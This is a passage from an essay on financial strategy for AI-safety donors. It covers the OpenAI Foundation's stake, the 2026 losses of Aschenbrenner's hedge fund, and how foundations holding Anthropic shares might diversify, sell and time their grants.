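The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original OpenAI, may own AI shares worth even more. An unsigned brief from AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts its stake at about 26% of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion in June, which matches OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The same percentage would then be worth about $325 billion, though selling new shares reduces the percentage.

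Because OpenAI isn't listed, the Foundation can sell shares only through private deals, and a large sale could take a long time to arrange. Its grants may depend more on how much cash it can raise than on what its stake is worth on paper. It has little chance to diversify before OpenAI goes public, which the company has put off until 2027.

A general fall in AI shares would probably reduce both fortunes at once. Price wars or a breakthrough at one developer could move them in opposite directions, so a charity with grants from both has some protection against setbacks at one company, but almost none against a loss of confidence in the whole industry.

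### The Situational Awareness fund in 2026

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, shows how quickly a large fortune in AI shares can shrink. The fund invests for its clients' profit and has never claimed to be a hedge for safety donors. Aschenbrenner had already seen a fortune disappear in 2022, when he worked for the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried financed to make grants to effective altruist causes. He later said, "From one day to the next, it was all gone" (Protos, *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up*, 2026).

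His hedge fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% over the nine months. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 left at the end of September.

Nearly all of the loss came in July. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies such as SanDisk, SK Hynix and CoreWeave, and several of its main holdings fell by half or more. Its short positions in software companies lost money at the same time, and its lenders demanded more collateral. According to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, Aschenbrenner told investors that traders also sold the shares they associated with the fund, and he compared the result to a bank run. The investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares overnight, at a discount. Some of those shares then recovered.

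Accounts of the sale and the borrowing differ. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that margin calls forced an emergency sale by a fund that had peaked at $45 billion. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* puts the fund's size before the sale at $20–24 billion and reports that its banks helped it reduce its positions in an orderly way. Both cite CNBC.

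The fund's 67% loss in July gives a rough idea of how much it borrowed. If its shares fell by 35% to 50% on average, it would have held $1.30 to $1.90 of them for every dollar of its own. Losses on its short positions would make the true figure lower, and private stakes that kept their value would make it higher.

The sale removed the fund's borrowing but left it less diversified, because the fund kept the assets it couldn't sell quickly. Its stake in Anthropic was about a fifth of its assets before July, according to Protos. Afterwards it was about half, or about $5 billion out of roughly $10 billion, according to figures in Schick's *Hedgefonds von deutschem KI-Wunderkind*.

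The 88.5% gain also stops at 30 September, just before AI shares fell again. Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), a hostile account, says that every share behind the fund's listed portfolio has since dropped by 36–58%, and that two-thirds of that portfolio was in call options. The Anthropic stake will have made up for some of this, because the fund bought into the May round at a split-adjusted $58.90 a share, and the shares closed 56% higher on 27 November.

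A foundation with the same shares and no loans would also have lost heavily in July, but no lender could have made it sell before the recovery. It could still have got into trouble by promising too much. Suppose its endowment had followed the fund's results and stood at $539 million in June, and it had promised $54 million a year in grants, a tenth of that. By September, that $54 million would have been 29% of what it had left. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner expects to borrow again, though less than before. A foundation has less reason to borrow, because its grantees need the money every year.

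### Whether a small donor should add to the bet

A small donor can't change how much the founders own, but she can take it into account. Suppose again that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a safety dollar does twice as much good in the fast case if the field has the same amount of money in both. Suppose also that a dollar does half as much good when other donors have twice as much to give. The table shows how much good $100 of her money does, on the same scale as the earlier example. In the third row, the other donors' wealth swings twice as much as the AI basket, as it might if they had invested with borrowed money or owned only one volatile company.

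| What the other donors hold | Their money if fast / slow | Her AI basket | Her ordinary fund | Her opposite portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | 110 / 110 | 185 | 165 | 145 |
| AI basket | 150 / 70 | 165 | 167 | 169 |
| AI shares with double the swings | 190 / 30 | 215 | 265 | 315 |

She does the most good with the AI basket if the other donors hold ordinary funds, but her choice makes almost no difference if they already hold the basket. In the third row, the ordinary fund beats the basket by 50, because a dollar is so valuable when the other donors have lost most of their money.

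AI safety probably lies somewhere between the second and third rows, or will once the founders start giving, so most small donors who fund the same work as the founders should not buy extra AI shares as a hedge. Dickens gave the same advice in 2022, but because he wanted donors to reduce their existing concentrated holdings first. One of the largest concentrated holdings is now in AI shares, so selling it reduces both concentration and dependence on AI.

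Betting against AI shares looks best in the table, but the table gives that portfolio the same average payout as the others, which short sellers rarely get. One of Todd's readers suggested something similar for donors who are so pessimistic about making AI safe that they hope for a crash and the extra time it would bring. A cheaper way to offset the other donors' exposure is to own fewer AI companies than an index fund does. An American index fund will soon include Anthropic too, since the company joins the Russell 1000 after trading closes on 11 December and might join the Nasdaq-100 ten days later, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026).

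Only donors who would fund the same projects count in this calculation. If she funds a campaign to pause AI development, Anthropic's founders may never give to it, however rich they become. Her situation is then closer to the first row, and an AI hedge could still make sense if the campaign needs more money when progress is fast. She would have to accept the conflict of interest of owning the shares.

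### How fast a foundation should sell

A foundation whose wealth is mostly in one AI company has a stronger reason to sell than an ordinary saver does. Todd noted that Nvidia option prices implied a volatility of about 60% a year. If Anthropic's shares are as volatile, volatility drag takes about 18 percentage points a year from the compound growth of a foundation that owns nothing else, compared with about one point for a broad fund with a volatility of 15%. The company's shares would have to return 17 points a year more than the fund to make up for this. Hedging can justify only 3.6 points of that gap, assuming the 30% correlation from *When to diversify?* and that the value of safety money varies by 20% a year.

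The drag is much smaller if the foundation keeps only some of the shares. With a fifth of its money in Anthropic, the drag from that holding is about 0.7 points, ignoring its correlation with the rest of the portfolio. Selling four-fifths of the shares therefore removes nearly all of the risk, and the remaining fifth still brings in money if AI companies boom.

A foundation may want to wait to sell because it thinks the shares are cheap. Aschenbrenner calls Anthropic "shockingly cheap". His fund has projected that the company's sales could reach a yearly rate of $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, while analysts expect $130 billion for all of that year. He could be right, but he also invited clients to add money just before the July collapse. A foundation that agrees with him can keep more than a fifth if its grants don't depend on his being right.

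A foundation can make sure it keeps its promises to grantees by selling enough shares to cover several years of grants. Suppose it has $1 billion of shares and gives $100 million a year. It sells $300 million of them now and keeps the cash in short-term bonds. If the share price halves and stays there for three years, the foundation pays its grants from the cash and has $350 million of shares left. Without the early sale, it would have to sell shares at half price to pay for the same grants, and would have only $200 million left. If the price doubles instead, the early sale leaves it with $1.4 billion rather than $1.7 billion, which is a reasonable sacrifice for being able to pay its grants in either case.

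Large sales also push the price down. *Anthropic Aktie* lists 13.2 billion shares outstanding, and the founders' pledged shares are about a tenth of them. With a multiplier of 1, selling all the pledged shares would lower the price by about 10% and cost charities roughly $6 billion at the offering price. The effect could be larger while few shares trade freely, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that only 6% of the company does. The release dates are also public, so other investors can sell first. Selling in instalments over two or three years makes sense for holders this large, but a foundation with $50 million of shares can sell in a week without moving the price much.

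### When to give now

Because of the lock-up, most of the founders' shares can't reach charities before late 2027, but many safety groups need money today. If a large amount arrives in 2028, a dollar given now could do much more good than one given then.

Suppose current safety spending is $1 billion a year and the founders add $1.24 billion, as in the earlier example at $91.88. If a dollar's usefulness is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar given before the founders' money arrives does 2.24 times as much good as one given after. A donor who invests her money instead would have to more than double it in little over a year to do as much good. If Anthropic's shares fell by 50%, she would still need a return of 62%. If the founders give only 1% of their pledge to safety over ten years, she would need about 12%, and waiting is reasonable.

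Money in 2028 could also be more useful than this assumes if good projects become more plentiful or fast progress makes the work more urgent. But new projects need people to run them, and training those people takes time. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A small donor who pays for a researcher's first year in 2027 may do more good than by competing with Anthropic's founders to fund the same researcher a year later.

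Coefficient Giving has also said it wants to spend faster in response to the new wealth. A donor who agrees can give most of her AI safety money now and keep a cash reserve in case a fall in AI shares leaves a good group unable to pay its staff.
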